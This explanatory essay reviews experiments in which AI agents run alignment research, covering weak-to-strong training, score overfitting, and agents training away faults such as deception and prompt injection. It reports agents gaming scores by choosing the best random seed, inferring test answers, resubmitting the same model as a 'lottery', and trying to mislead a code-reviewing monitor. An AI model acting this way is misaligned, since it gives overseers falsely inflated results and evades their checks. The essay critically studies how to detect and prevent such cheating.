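Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built such a record for agents running on GPT-5.5. The agent must enter each hypothesis in a registry with a testable prediction and an initial probability. It can change the probability only by attaching evidence, and if the evidence is a calculation, it must also certify that the result is sound. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only if the probability is at least 80%, and as refuted only if it is at most 20%. The registry keeps every entry, so the agent can't quietly rewrite a prediction after seeing the result.

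They gave the agent questions about a machine-learning model of the forces between atoms, such as which crystal structures the model favours for a family of oxides, and why. In one run it entered 16 hypotheses and settled or set aside all of them. On another question, it gave a plausible textbook mechanism a 50% chance, then lowered this to 14% after testing it. It then proposed a refined version at 58% and later refuted that too. Anyone can read this history in the registry, whereas in an ordinary agent's log it would be hard to find among pages of text.

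An agent without the registry spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. This contrast is partly a result of the design, because that agent had no tool for recording a probability. Takahara and Mizoguchi also ran each kind of agent only three times, and they compared how the agents worked but not how accurate their answers were.

The registry can't make the agent's tests severe, either, because the agent chooses its own probabilities and certifies its own calculations. No hypothesis that started above 70% ever fell below 50%. Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge that this could mean either that the agent was confident only when it should have been or that it tested its favoured hypotheses too leniently. Its final rule for the oxides is a ranked list, with compounds of carbon and sulphur first, then those of selenium and tellurium, then a group of heavy metals, then the rest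 according to the size of their ions. Such a list is easy to vary, since the agent can accommodate a compound that doesn't fit by adding another exception. However, the agent also used its final rules to predict the structures of compounds it hadn't yet examined, and these predictions were correct.

The record-keeping software that Yu and colleagues tested on invented laws of physics leaves less to the agent's judgement. Each hypothesis is a small program that predicts experimental results. Whenever a new result arrives, the software reruns every hypothesis on all the data so far and marks where each one agrees or conflicts with the data. The agent still assigns the probabilities, but it can't overlook an old result that contradicts its latest idea. When the agent first submits an answer, the software shows it the whole record and lets it revise the answer, run more experiments or confirm.

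Yu and colleagues first classified the mistakes in failed runs. In about a quarter, the agent recognised evidence against its hypothesis but kept it anyway, like Claude with the ester. In others it misread or invented results, or considered too few ideas. With the software, agents made fewer unsupported claims and less often kept a hypothesis despite contrary evidence. On a benchmark where agents work out what controls the speed of an enzyme reaction, the software raised accuracy by up to 21% relative to the best alternative method. These gains count against the view that only better language models can help. However, the software works this well only because each hypothesis yields numerical predictions that a computer can check, and most hypotheses about why a language model behaves as it does are not yet that precise.

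Neither system would stop an agent from entering a false result. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest adding automatic checks or a second agent that audits the evidence, which should catch many honest mistakes. To guard against invented data, the instruments would also have to send results directly to the record, as they did to Adam's database.

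## AI agents that searched for ways to train a strong model from a weak teacher

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which nine AI agents searched for ways to train a strong model from a weak teacher, an open problem in alignment research. Two researchers had reached a score of 0.23 out of 1, and the agents raised it to 0.97. A separate server scored every attempt, so the agents could not invent their scores. But they could request as many scores as they liked, and some found ways to raise the score without solving the problem.

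### A weak teacher and a strong student

OpenAI's Superalignment team needed a way for people to supervise models whose work they cannot follow. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) proposed studying this problem by analogy, with a small model in place of the human. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. In addition to this weak-to-strong supervision, they trained the large model on correct answers to get a ceiling for what it could achieve.

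The performance gap recovered, or PGR, measures how close the student gets to that ceiling:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 75%. A student that reaches 69% has recovered 9 of the 15 points, so its PGR is 0.6. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

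A student can outperform its teacher because it may already know a lot about the task from its earlier training, so the teacher only has to show it which task to do. But the student may also learn to copy the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found both effects to some degree in models related to GPT-4. Students almost always beat their teachers. On language tasks with the largest size difference between student and teacher, the typical PGR was about 0.25, and it rose to nearly 0.8 when the training also rewarded the student for being confident in its predictions. On predicting which chat responses people prefer, a standard step in alignment training, the PGR was only about 0.1.

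Burns and colleagues name two ways the analogy is imperfect and the real problem may be harder. Future models will probably be very good at imitating people, so they may copy human errors more readily than today's models copy the errors of a small model. Today's models were also trained on plenty of human work at the level the researchers are trying to elicit, whereas nobody has written superhuman answers for a future model to learn from.

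Improving on these results wasn't easy for people. In EleutherAI's *weak to strong*, researchers tried several changes to the training on small open models, and most didn't help.

### Nine agents and a scoring server

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The models' main task was to judge which of two chat responses was better. The agents were copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own workspace, and they shared a forum for findings and a store of code. They had no access to the correct answers. After training a student, an agent sent the student's predictions to a server, which returned the performance gap recovered (PGR).

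Each agent also started with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Without the suggestions, the agents soon settled on a few kinds of method, and their best PGR was a little under three times the human score, compared with more than four times with the suggestions.

The human score came from two of the researchers, who spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. The agents then worked for five more days, or 800 hours combined, and cost about $18,000.

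The comparison is somewhat unfair to the researchers because they were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and began with the researchers' code. The result shows how much an inexpensive, extensive search can add to a week of human work, but not how the agents would compare with people who had spent 800 hours looking for new methods.

### A method with a reason behind it

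Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods in detail, with PGRs from 0.62 to 0.93. One of them, called EM posterior, scored 0.78. It treats the teacher as an unreliable instrument and estimates how far to trust each reading:

1. Ask the untrained strong model which response is better, using several wordings and both orders, and record how strongly it leans each way.
2. For each example, note the teacher's confidence, the strong model's average leaning, how much that leaning varied, and whether the two models agree.
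3. Estimate how the teacher's error rate depends on these features, by finding the error rates that make its actual labels most probable.
4. Use Bayes' rule to combine the teacher's label with the strong model's leaning. This gives a probability that each response is the better one.
5. Train the strong model on those probabilities, use its new predictions to improve the estimates in steps 3 and 4, and repeat once.

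Suppose the strong model leans 70% towards response A, but the teacher prefers B. If the teacher is right about 60% of such examples, the probability that A is better is

0.7 × 0.4 / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.28 / 0.46 = 61%

and the student learns to favour A despite the label. If the teacher were right 90% of the time, the same calculation would give 21%, and the label would win.

This is a real reason to expect the method to work, and it also implies when the method should fail. The method works only if the strong model's leanings carry some information and the two models make different mistakes. If both models prefer longer responses, each will seem to confirm the other, and the method will assign more confidence to the wrong label. Step 3 would not reveal this, because the agent has no correct labels to compare with. Someone could test the account by replacing the leanings with random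 numbers, which should remove the method's advantage over ordinary training on the teacher's labels.

The agents often removed parts of a method to see whether the score fell. This shows which parts matter on one dataset, but not why. Some details of EM posterior, such as repeating the estimates twice instead of five times, have no evident justification beyond the score.

Two other methods show how little a high score says about the reason offered for it. One, called Overlap Density, prefers examples on which the teacher is about 89% confident, on the grounds that higher confidence may come from a shortcut. Another, MDL Curriculum, trains first on the half of the examples where the teacher is most confident, on the grounds that those labels are the most reliable. The two reasons pull in opposite directions, yet the methods scored 0.75 and 0.68, both far above the human result. (The preference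 for 89% is only one of four ingredients in Overlap Density, so it may contribute very little.)

### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

To find out whether the methods depended on the chat data, the researchers applied two of them to the new tasks of judging whether maths solutions and code were correct. They could adjust settings for each task but not add or remove parts of a method. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The code score was about twice the best human-tuned result. The second-best method scored 0.75 on maths but reduced performance on code.

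Wen and colleagues attribute that failure to the second method's heavy reliance on the answers the strong model gives before training, which are much worse on code than on maths. This is the kind of explanation Woodward's account requires, since it implies that the method would succeed on code with a strong model whose initial answers were better. They don't report testing this prediction.

The researchers also tested one method in Anthropic's production training system, using data about which responses people find helpful. It improved Claude Sonnet 4 by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The technical report identifies this method as EM posterior, which scored 0.78, although Anthropic's summary calls it the most effective method and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the winning method's effect vanished in production. The method that scored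 0.97 may never have been tested in production.

Wen and colleagues attribute the null result to the strong model's leanings being too weak on the production data to correct the teacher's labels. Weak leanings are one of the two conditions under which the method should fail, but the result would support this explanation better if someone had measured the leanings first and predicted it. The researchers suspect that making the model choose A or B in a single token was too crude, and that it would lean more strongly if it could reason first. If so, letting it reason should make the method start to work, which a further trial could check.

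### Shortcuts that passed the tests

The agents also found ways to score well without using the teacher. On the maths task, one noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually right and had the strong model always choose it. On the code task, agents grouped programs that probably came from the same language model and worked out which groups tended to be correct. Some agents ran the programs to see whether they worked.

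Agents also found tricks that exploited the scoring. Some trained the same model with many random seeds (the numbers that determine a training run's random choices), kept the one with the best score, and built the next round on it. Agents also used small differences between repeated scores to infer the correct answers to individual test questions.

The researchers had predicted none of this, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten in hundreds of hours. Anthropic says its researchers detected and disqualified the entries that used these tricks. They also used the chat task for the main search because it was the hardest of the three to game.

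Out-of-distribution tests didn't reliably expose the shortcuts, which is the most worrying finding. The researchers had a second maths test with problems from a different source and a second code test with harder problems. Methods that exploited patterns in the data still scored highly on both, probably because the researchers had collected the solutions to the new problems in the same way. The invented lie detector would also have passed its out-of-distribution test if the lies in the sales conversations had followed the word "pretend".

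The maths shortcut was to pick the most common answer, which is usually right because correct solutions all agree, while wrong ones tend to go wrong in different ways. The shortcut is therefore more than a mined correlation, and it should hold on plenty of new data. However, it doesn't answer the question the agents were supposed to study, which was how a strong model can learn from a weak teacher. No amount of new data of the same kind would reveal this, but a person who reads the method can see it at once.

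### How repeated scoring inflates a result

Even without deliberate tricks, the agents' scores were likely too high. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring turned their held-out test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods.

Suppose an agent trains 100 models that all have a true accuracy of 60%, and tests them on the same 1,000 questions. The standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or 1.55 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard errors above the mean, so the best model will seem about 3.9 points better than it is. If the gap between teacher and ceiling is 15 points, luck alone would add 0.26 to the measured PGR, slightly more than the researchers achieved in a week.

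The calculation assumes that the models' errors are independent. In practice, similar models get many of the same questions wrong, so their scores differ less by chance. If the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.75, the gain halves to about 1.9 points, or 0.13 in PGR.

Simple luck of this kind couldn't have taken the agents from 0.23 to 0.97, because with the same 15-point gap that would be a rise of 11 points, or about seven standard errors. But an agent can gain much more than this luck allows if it uses earlier scores to decide what to submit next. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) describe a simple way to do this on questions with two possible answers. The agent submits many sets of random guesses, keeps the sets that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. The table shows the approximate results on 1,000 questions.

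| Sets of random guesses | Best single set | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% |

On new questions, the majority vote would be right half the time.

People can do something similar without meaning to when they check patterns on held-out data, which looks like good practice, and then reuse that data for the final test. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) created 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random measurements and a label decided by a coin toss. They picked 500 measurements that were correlated with the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier. When they tested it on the same held-out data, it appeared to be over 63% accurate, but its true accuracy was 50%.

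Their remedy is the reusable holdout, which lets analysts consult the held-out data only through a program. If a result is about the same on the training data and the held-out data, the program returns the training score, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the held-out data. If the two scores differ by more than a set margin, the program returns the held-out score with random noise added, and it does this only a limited number of times. With this program in place, the classifier no longer seemed to work on random data. When Dwork and colleagues made 20 of the measurements slightly informative, the same procedure still found a good classifier.

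Blum and Hardt's ladder is simpler. The server announces a new score only if it beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With ordinary scoring, the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 makes it ten times as large. Blum and Hardt's bound for the ladder grows by only about a quarter over the same range. The ladder would also have made it much harder for the agents to extract individual answers, because changing one answer in 1,000 moves the accuracy by a tenth of a percentage point, well below any sensible margin.

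Both remedies protect against overfitting to particular test questions. They would not have stopped the agent that always chose the most common answer, because its accuracy was also high on new questions.

### How often this happens in practice

The mathematics describes what could happen in bad cases, and researchers have disagreed about how common those cases are. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) cites contests on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, as clear evidence that reusing a test set often causes significant overfitting. But a later study of about a hundred Kaggle contests found little sign of substantial overfitting, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021). *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) says its authors were "deeply surprised" by such results, because thousands of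 papers had used the same few benchmarks.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect of choosing models by their test scores. They trained 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. In each run they tried 30 combinations of settings, including the random seed, and compared the model that scored best on the test set with the one they would have chosen using separate validation data. Choosing on the test set inflated accuracy by 0.1 to 1.6 points on the three tasks they report in most detail. On one image task, both methods led to the same model almost half the time. On every task, the best type of model was the same under both methods, and the rest of the ranking hardly changed.

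This result supports using the scores to pick the best method. It gives less support to claims about how much of the gap a method has closed, since 1.6 points of a 15-point gap would still add 0.11 to the PGR. Fregonara and colleagues also chose their settings at random, whereas the agents learned from earlier scores, and they warn that more adaptive searches could overfit more.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, studied agents that do learn from earlier scores. Claude agents developed models for eight datasets over up to several hundred rounds, seeing only a score each round. The models' scores stayed close to their results on data that had not been used for feedback. The agents did just as well with a version of the ladder that reported only whether each model had beaten the previous best.

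Such limited feedback also makes it possible to bound the score's error. If an agent makes at most 50 submissions, it could have received only about 14 million different sequences of replies by its seventh improvement. With 5,000 test questions, that is few enough to guarantee with 95% confidence that the score is within 4.7 points of its true value, however the agent uses the replies.

Bertran, Roth and Wu think agents rarely overfit because successful methods are simple. They had one agent summarise a method in at most 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words, and gave the summary to a fresh agent that had the training data but no access to the scores. The fresh agent matched the original result in 38 of 41 cases. A summary that short can't hold much information about the quirks of thousands of test questions.

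They then tried to make the idea fail by giving agents the validation data and telling them to maximise the score at all costs. In 38 of 102 cases, the score was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data. Fresh agents given summaries of up to 128 tokens failed to reproduce any of those 38 scores. They also failed in 6 of the other 64 cases, so the test raises some false alarms, but it would be easy to add to an experiment like Anthropic's. However, it would not catch a trick like "choose the most common answer", which a fresh agent could easily reproduce from those five words.

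Other research agents have done worse. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on MLE-bench, a collection of machine-learning contests for agents. Choosing each agent's final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of entries that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that rise is luck, because choosing by test score favours entries that happened to do well on the test. *AIRA_2* also attributes some of it to agents gaming their own reported scores and reusing the same validation data throughout a long search.

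The evidence suggests that the 0.97 is too high, but probably not by enough to change the conclusion that the agents found much better methods. The best support for this conclusion is the score of 0.94 on maths, which the agents hadn't used to develop the method. There are two reasons for caution. First, all three of Anthropic's tasks had only two possible answers, and *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) argues that such tests are the easiest to overfit. Second, some agents deliberately exploited the scoring, which makes their search more like the case in which Bertran, Roth and Wu's agents did overfit. Agents log every failed attempt, so the researchers can at least count them.

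### Evaluation as the bottleneck

Anthropic concludes that the main bottleneck in alignment research could shift from having ideas to evaluating them. Critics of automated research often say that AI systems lack research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. Anthropic replies that an agent costs $22 an hour and can try the unpromising ideas too, and that several directions worked even though the researchers expected them to fail. It was harder for the researchers to get a score that went up only when the problem was closer to a solution. Wen and colleagues therefore want people to concentrate on finding measures that agents can optimise without overfitting.

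This is convincing for problems that have a trustworthy score, but Anthropic chose this problem because it has one, and acknowledges that most alignment problems don't. Even here, the server could calculate a PGR only because the researchers knew the correct answers. People supervising a superhuman model wouldn't know them, so they would have to choose a method using problems they can check and then rely on it for problems they can't. Burns and colleagues faced a small version of this difficulty. They checked their students against the correct answers many times while developing their methods, so they held back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks. Nobody could hold back superhuman problems for such a test, because nobody would know the answers.

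People would need to know why a method works to rely on it there, and Burns and colleagues say much the same. Designing a good evaluation also takes some theory. The researchers' out-of-distribution tests missed the shortcuts because the tests varied the problems but not the solutions. To design better tests, the researchers would have needed some idea of what the agents' methods might be relying on.

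Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually help with problems that have no clear score, by training agents to judge research that people find hard to assess. The methods would then have to work for judging research, which is much further from chat preferences than code is. One of the two methods already failed on code.

The researchers also worry about what agents will produce if people reward them only for results. For now, Wen and colleagues find the agents' methods understandable, and say that checking them takes far less time than inventing them would. But they expect this to change, and Anthropic warns of an "alien science" whose ideas people can't verify. Wen and colleagues write that at that point "science is no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing". As a remedy, they suggest legibility training, which would reward agents for work that people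 can follow.

Legibility training could teach agents to write explanations that are clear and persuasive but wrong. The reward would be safer if it depended on what a reader can do with the explanation. For example, a reader could study an agent's account of EM posterior and then predict which of several new datasets EM posterior will fail on. The agent would be rewarded only if the predictions were correct. Chen and colleagues took a more modest step in their August study by not letting agents revise their write-ups after seeing the score.

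## AI agents that trained away ten measured faults

The agents in Anthropic's April experiment were told to raise a single score, and some found ways to do so without solving the problem. In August 2026 Chen and colleagues gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 a more practical task, with more safeguards around the score. The agents had to train ten known faults out of small language models, and they made progress on all ten. Chen and colleagues first used the word "reliably" in their title, but have since renamed the paper *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). The new title is more accurate because other researchers had defined and measured these faults before the agents started.

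Five agents worked on each fault. Their score, like the PGR, was the share of a gap that they closed, here the gap between the untrained model's benchmark result and a perfect one. The table gives the best method's overall score for each fault.

| Fault | What the model does | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Games a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
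| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request disguised to get past its refusals | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets people's demographic group affect what it writes about them | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
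| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

### Why one neglected benchmark sinks the score

An agent that optimises one benchmark may train the model to do well on that benchmark instead of removing the fault. Chen and colleagues therefore used three to five benchmarks for each fault. For jailbreaks, one test added a string of characters that weakens refusals, another asked the model to play a role, and a third reworded the harmful request. The overall score was the geometric mean, which multiplies the n shares together and takes the nth root.

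| Shares closed on three benchmarks | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 60%, 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 90%, 90%, 1% | 60% | 20% |
| 90%, 90%, 0% | 60% | 0% |

An agent that makes no progress on the hardest benchmark scores zero under the geometric mean, but could still score 60% under an ordinary average. The best method for sycophancy closed 68% of the gap on one benchmark and 33% on another, but its overall score was 26%, which implies that it closed only about 8% on the third.

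Chen and colleagues also tested whether the variety of benchmarks mattered. One team of agents optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark and closed 71% of the gap on it. The winning method closed only 2% of the gap on a second benchmark, and on a third it left the model worse than before training. Three other teams worked on jailbreaks, each with a different benchmark. Every team raised its own score, but its best method changed the results on the benchmarks it hadn't seen by less than three percentage points on average.

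This is the clearest causal evidence in the study, because Chen and colleagues changed what the agents optimised and kept most of the set-up the same. It is evidence about how to run a search, but it doesn't explain how any method works.

Using several benchmarks also helps little if the same trick raises the scores on all of them. A model that refuses everything would pass every jailbreak test. In another experiment, agents spent a week reducing ten faults at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues had set a limit on refusals of harmless requests, and the highest-scoring submission, which got 48 on a joint scale of 0 to 100, exceeded it. The best submission within the limits got 22.

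### The hidden benchmark and the check for lost abilities

Agents can overfit a whole set of benchmarks, so each fault also had a hidden benchmark. Chen and colleagues stored it under a user account that the agents' software had no permission to read. For all ten faults, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

This test was much more demanding for some faults than for others. For prompt injection, the hidden benchmark put the malicious instructions in a new setting, where the model was using software tools. For power seeking, it used unseen games from the same collection that the agents were already optimising.

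Chen and colleagues also required each hidden benchmark to involve the same mechanism as the visible ones. They count lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, so success at training away the first isn't evidence about the second. People had to decide which tests share a mechanism, and in doing so they supplied a small theory of the fault.

Training can also remove a fault by making the model worse at everything. To prevent this, a separate program tested each trained model on general knowledge, school mathematics and following instructions. It rejected a method if the 95% confidence interval for any of these results lay entirely below the untrained model's interval.

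This check was too lenient. All ten winning methods made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, yet all ten passed. If training had no effect on this ability and the results were independent, all ten scores would fall about one time in a thousand. Comparing the two scores directly would have been stricter than requiring their intervals to separate, and would flag a fall of about 10 points for a model that starts at 60% on the 200 test prompts. Chen and colleagues accept that the check rules out only a collapse, and the revised abstract says that the methods "largely" preserve general ability. Anthropic's summary still says that Claude found fixes without degrading capabilities.

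A small model can learn good behaviour by copying a better one, which would not show whether the agent's method works. To guard against this, a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read the code before each training run and rejected it if it used benchmark data or text written by the agent or a larger model. A second reviewer checked that the code matched the agent's description of it. The main reviewer was the same model as the agents, so it may have missed some of the same problems they did.

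### Freezing the method paper before the results

The agents' write-ups guard against a different error, inventing a reason for a result after seeing it. Each agent wrote a short paper describing its method and why it should work, and the software froze the text before training began.

Psychologists and medical researchers do something similar when they preregister a study, publicly committing to their hypotheses and analysis before they collect data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, traces psychologists' adoption of the practice to a large project that repeated published experiments. Statistically significant results appeared in 97% of the originals but only 36% of the repetitions.

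Medical trials provide some evidence for preregistration. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 published later. The public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but other things changed too, including the standard treatments that new drugs had to beat.

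Results in psychology are more mixed. *Preregistration in practice* compared preregistered studies with similar studies that weren't preregistered, and found that the preregistered ones had neither a lower share of positive results nor smaller effects. But results did differ for Registered Reports, which, as *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research* explains, a journal accepts before anyone collects the data and publishes whatever the outcome. *Preregistration in practice* also reports that 44% of Registered Reports had positive results, compared with 96% of ordinary articles.

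Enforcement is a likely reason for the difference. Even in medicine, researchers changed the main outcome of many registered trials after the start date, according to *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*. Software can make such changes much harder. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) recommends building the commitment into AI-assisted research, for instance by hiding the results until the researcher has chosen a question. Chen and colleagues' agents likewise could not edit a frozen paper.

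But the frozen papers lack the most useful part of a preregistration, a specific prediction that could fail. Agents were instructed to explain briefly why a method should work, without claiming an outcome. If a method raised the score, the paper's explanation stood whether or not it was correct. An agent could also write another paper whenever a method failed. These retries are less of a problem than they would be in psychology, because the leaderboard kept the failures and Chen and colleagues report how many methods the agents tried.

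Preregistration is also harder to trust in AI experiments, since anyone can run one in minutes before "preregistering" it. Vaccaro tested whether language models' estimates move towards a number they have just seen. Across 2,430 reasonable versions of the experiment, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher could try several versions and preregister the one that gave the result they wanted.

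Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest committing to a procedure and then running it on the next suitable model a company releases. They tried this with seven set-ups that had produced a false finding on an earlier model, and six of them no longer produced it on the next model. Alignment researchers could do the same with training methods, and they usually care most about the next model.

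AI agents can also be checked in a way that human scientists can't. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) proposes replaying an agent's analysis to learn how it selects results, and then correcting the reported p-value for that selection.

### Larger models, audits and an early Opus 4.8

Chen and colleagues next used the winning methods to train models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and these models also improved on the hidden benchmark. In the largest jump, a method developed on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters also worked on a Phi model with 14 billion. Success in a model from a different company is good evidence that the method didn't depend on quirks of the Llama model. However, even the Phi model is small by current standards.

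Chen and colleagues also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model, the auditor, invents a scenario and talks to the model under test to try to provoke the fault. A judge then scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most harmful. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every fault, in conversations of one, three and five turns. Petri is a cleaner test than the hidden benchmark because they had already used the benchmark to choose among the leading methods. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge, so it could make the same mistakes in both roles.

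For two faults, they audited methods from different places on the leaderboard, using three-turn conversations.

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The top-ranked methods scored higher on the benchmarks than the mid-ranked ones, but their audit results were barely different. The agents may have already learned all they could from the benchmarks, or the small models may have had little room left to improve. Chen and colleagues haven't tested these explanations. Even after training with the winning method for reducing deception, the model still behaved quite badly when an auditor pushed it.

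The last experiment was closer to how a developer might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set had around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

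This is impressive for so little data, but the agent was optimising the Petri score itself. The 65% is the best of many attempts to improve that score, whereas Anthropic's normal training has to achieve many things that the audit doesn't cover.

### Agents that played the lottery

After the main runs, AI monitors read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning. Chen and colleagues excluded the 39 attempts (2.4%) in which the monitors found cheating. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, the agent used training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the code reviewer. Some attempts involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported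 method.

The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitors noticed. In *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, researchers at Arcadia Impact describe how easy cheating is to miss. In one run, an agent made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row, but a researcher who knew the task well thought that every agent had done useful work. In another, where AI judges scored a blog post, all the agents ended up resubmitting the same text and went back to it after the researchers told them to try something new.

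In Arcadia's most successful run, the agents reached the maximum score almost immediately. Since they could not raise it further, they designed harder tests for themselves and found a better method. This suggests that pursuing a score can hold agents back as well as guide them.

### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the faults, from 28 people with experience in AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, the agents' method closed 82% of the gap and the best human idea closed 68%. For jailbreaks, the agents' method closed 67% and the best human idea closed 10%.

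The conditions strongly favored the agents. Each person had up to eight hours per idea and couldn't test or revise it. The agents' result is the best of about 150 scored methods, which inflates it, and after each attempt they could see which benchmark was lowering their score. The geometric mean increased this advantage because a human idea that did well on two benchmarks but achieved nothing on the third scored zero overall, and its author had no chance to fix it.

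Anthropic's chart for deception makes the contrast look even greater by comparing 85%, the average of the best methods from several runs, with 20%, the average of all six human ideas. Chen and colleagues are more careful not to treat the results as a direct comparison, and they suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

The cost argument is stronger. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea. Five agents at $4 an hour each would cost about $128 in that time, not counting the computers that trained the models, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

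Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results either. Chen and colleagues infer that the agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. That inference applies only to choosing a method, because people had already chosen the faults, benchmarks and rules. Even the agents that started without a human idea had read human researchers' published work.

### Whether anyone learned why the methods work

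The agents relied heavily on that published work. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one known technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge found surprising, the winning method did much better in audits for power seeking but worse in audits for sycophancy.

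Still, some of the methods are based on real explanations. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both train the model to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. Both assume that the model still represents the truth internally and that pressure prevents it from giving a truthful answer. The human proposal cites evidence for this assumption, but that evidence predates the agents' work. Researchers copied internal activity from an unpressured prompt into the same model while it was processing a pressured one, and its resistance to pressure rose from 49% to 86%.

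A model trained only to correct false statements might learn to contradict everything, so the agent added its own idea of pairing each false statement with a true one in otherwise identical text. The model then had to base its response on whether the statement was true. If this explanation is right, training without the true statements should produce a model that wrongly "corrects" its users. Chen and colleagues don't report testing this, though it would be easy to check.

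They did run one experiment that restricted what the agents could use against sycophancy.

| What the agents could use | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training on example answers, with any permitted data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus matching the word probabilities of a frozen copy of the model | 18.7% |
| Any permitted method | 26.4% |

Most of the improvement came from matching the frozen copy. Many of the unrestricted methods also altered the copy's internal activity to make it less sycophantic, which may account for much of the remaining difference. These results help someone choose a method, but they don't explain why matching probabilities works so much better than copying answers. Each row also comes from a single search on one small model, and Chen and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison on the hidden benchmark.

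The agents' methods also became more complicated over time. More complicated methods scored higher overall, but mostly because they came later. Among methods from the same stage of a search, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed. Many of the added parts may therefore do nothing, which would make those methods easy to vary, in Deutsch's terms.

### When a remedy without a theory is enough

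Medicine has long used treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 that it blocks the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. They could do so responsibly because they saw whether patients got better. Similarly, a developer who can measure sycophancy can apply one of the agents' methods, test the model again and discard the method if it fails. Waiting for a theory would leave users with a sycophantic model in the meantime.

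Vane's discovery was still useful. Prostaglandins also protect the stomach lining, so it helped explain why aspirin causes ulcers. Without a theory, developers find side effects only where they look. Chen and colleagues checked three abilities, and even there they allowed a consistent decline. They also didn't test whether the improvements survive the extensive further training on other tasks that a developer would normally do. Repeating the tests after every stage of training would deal with much of this, and seems to cost little compared with training a large model.

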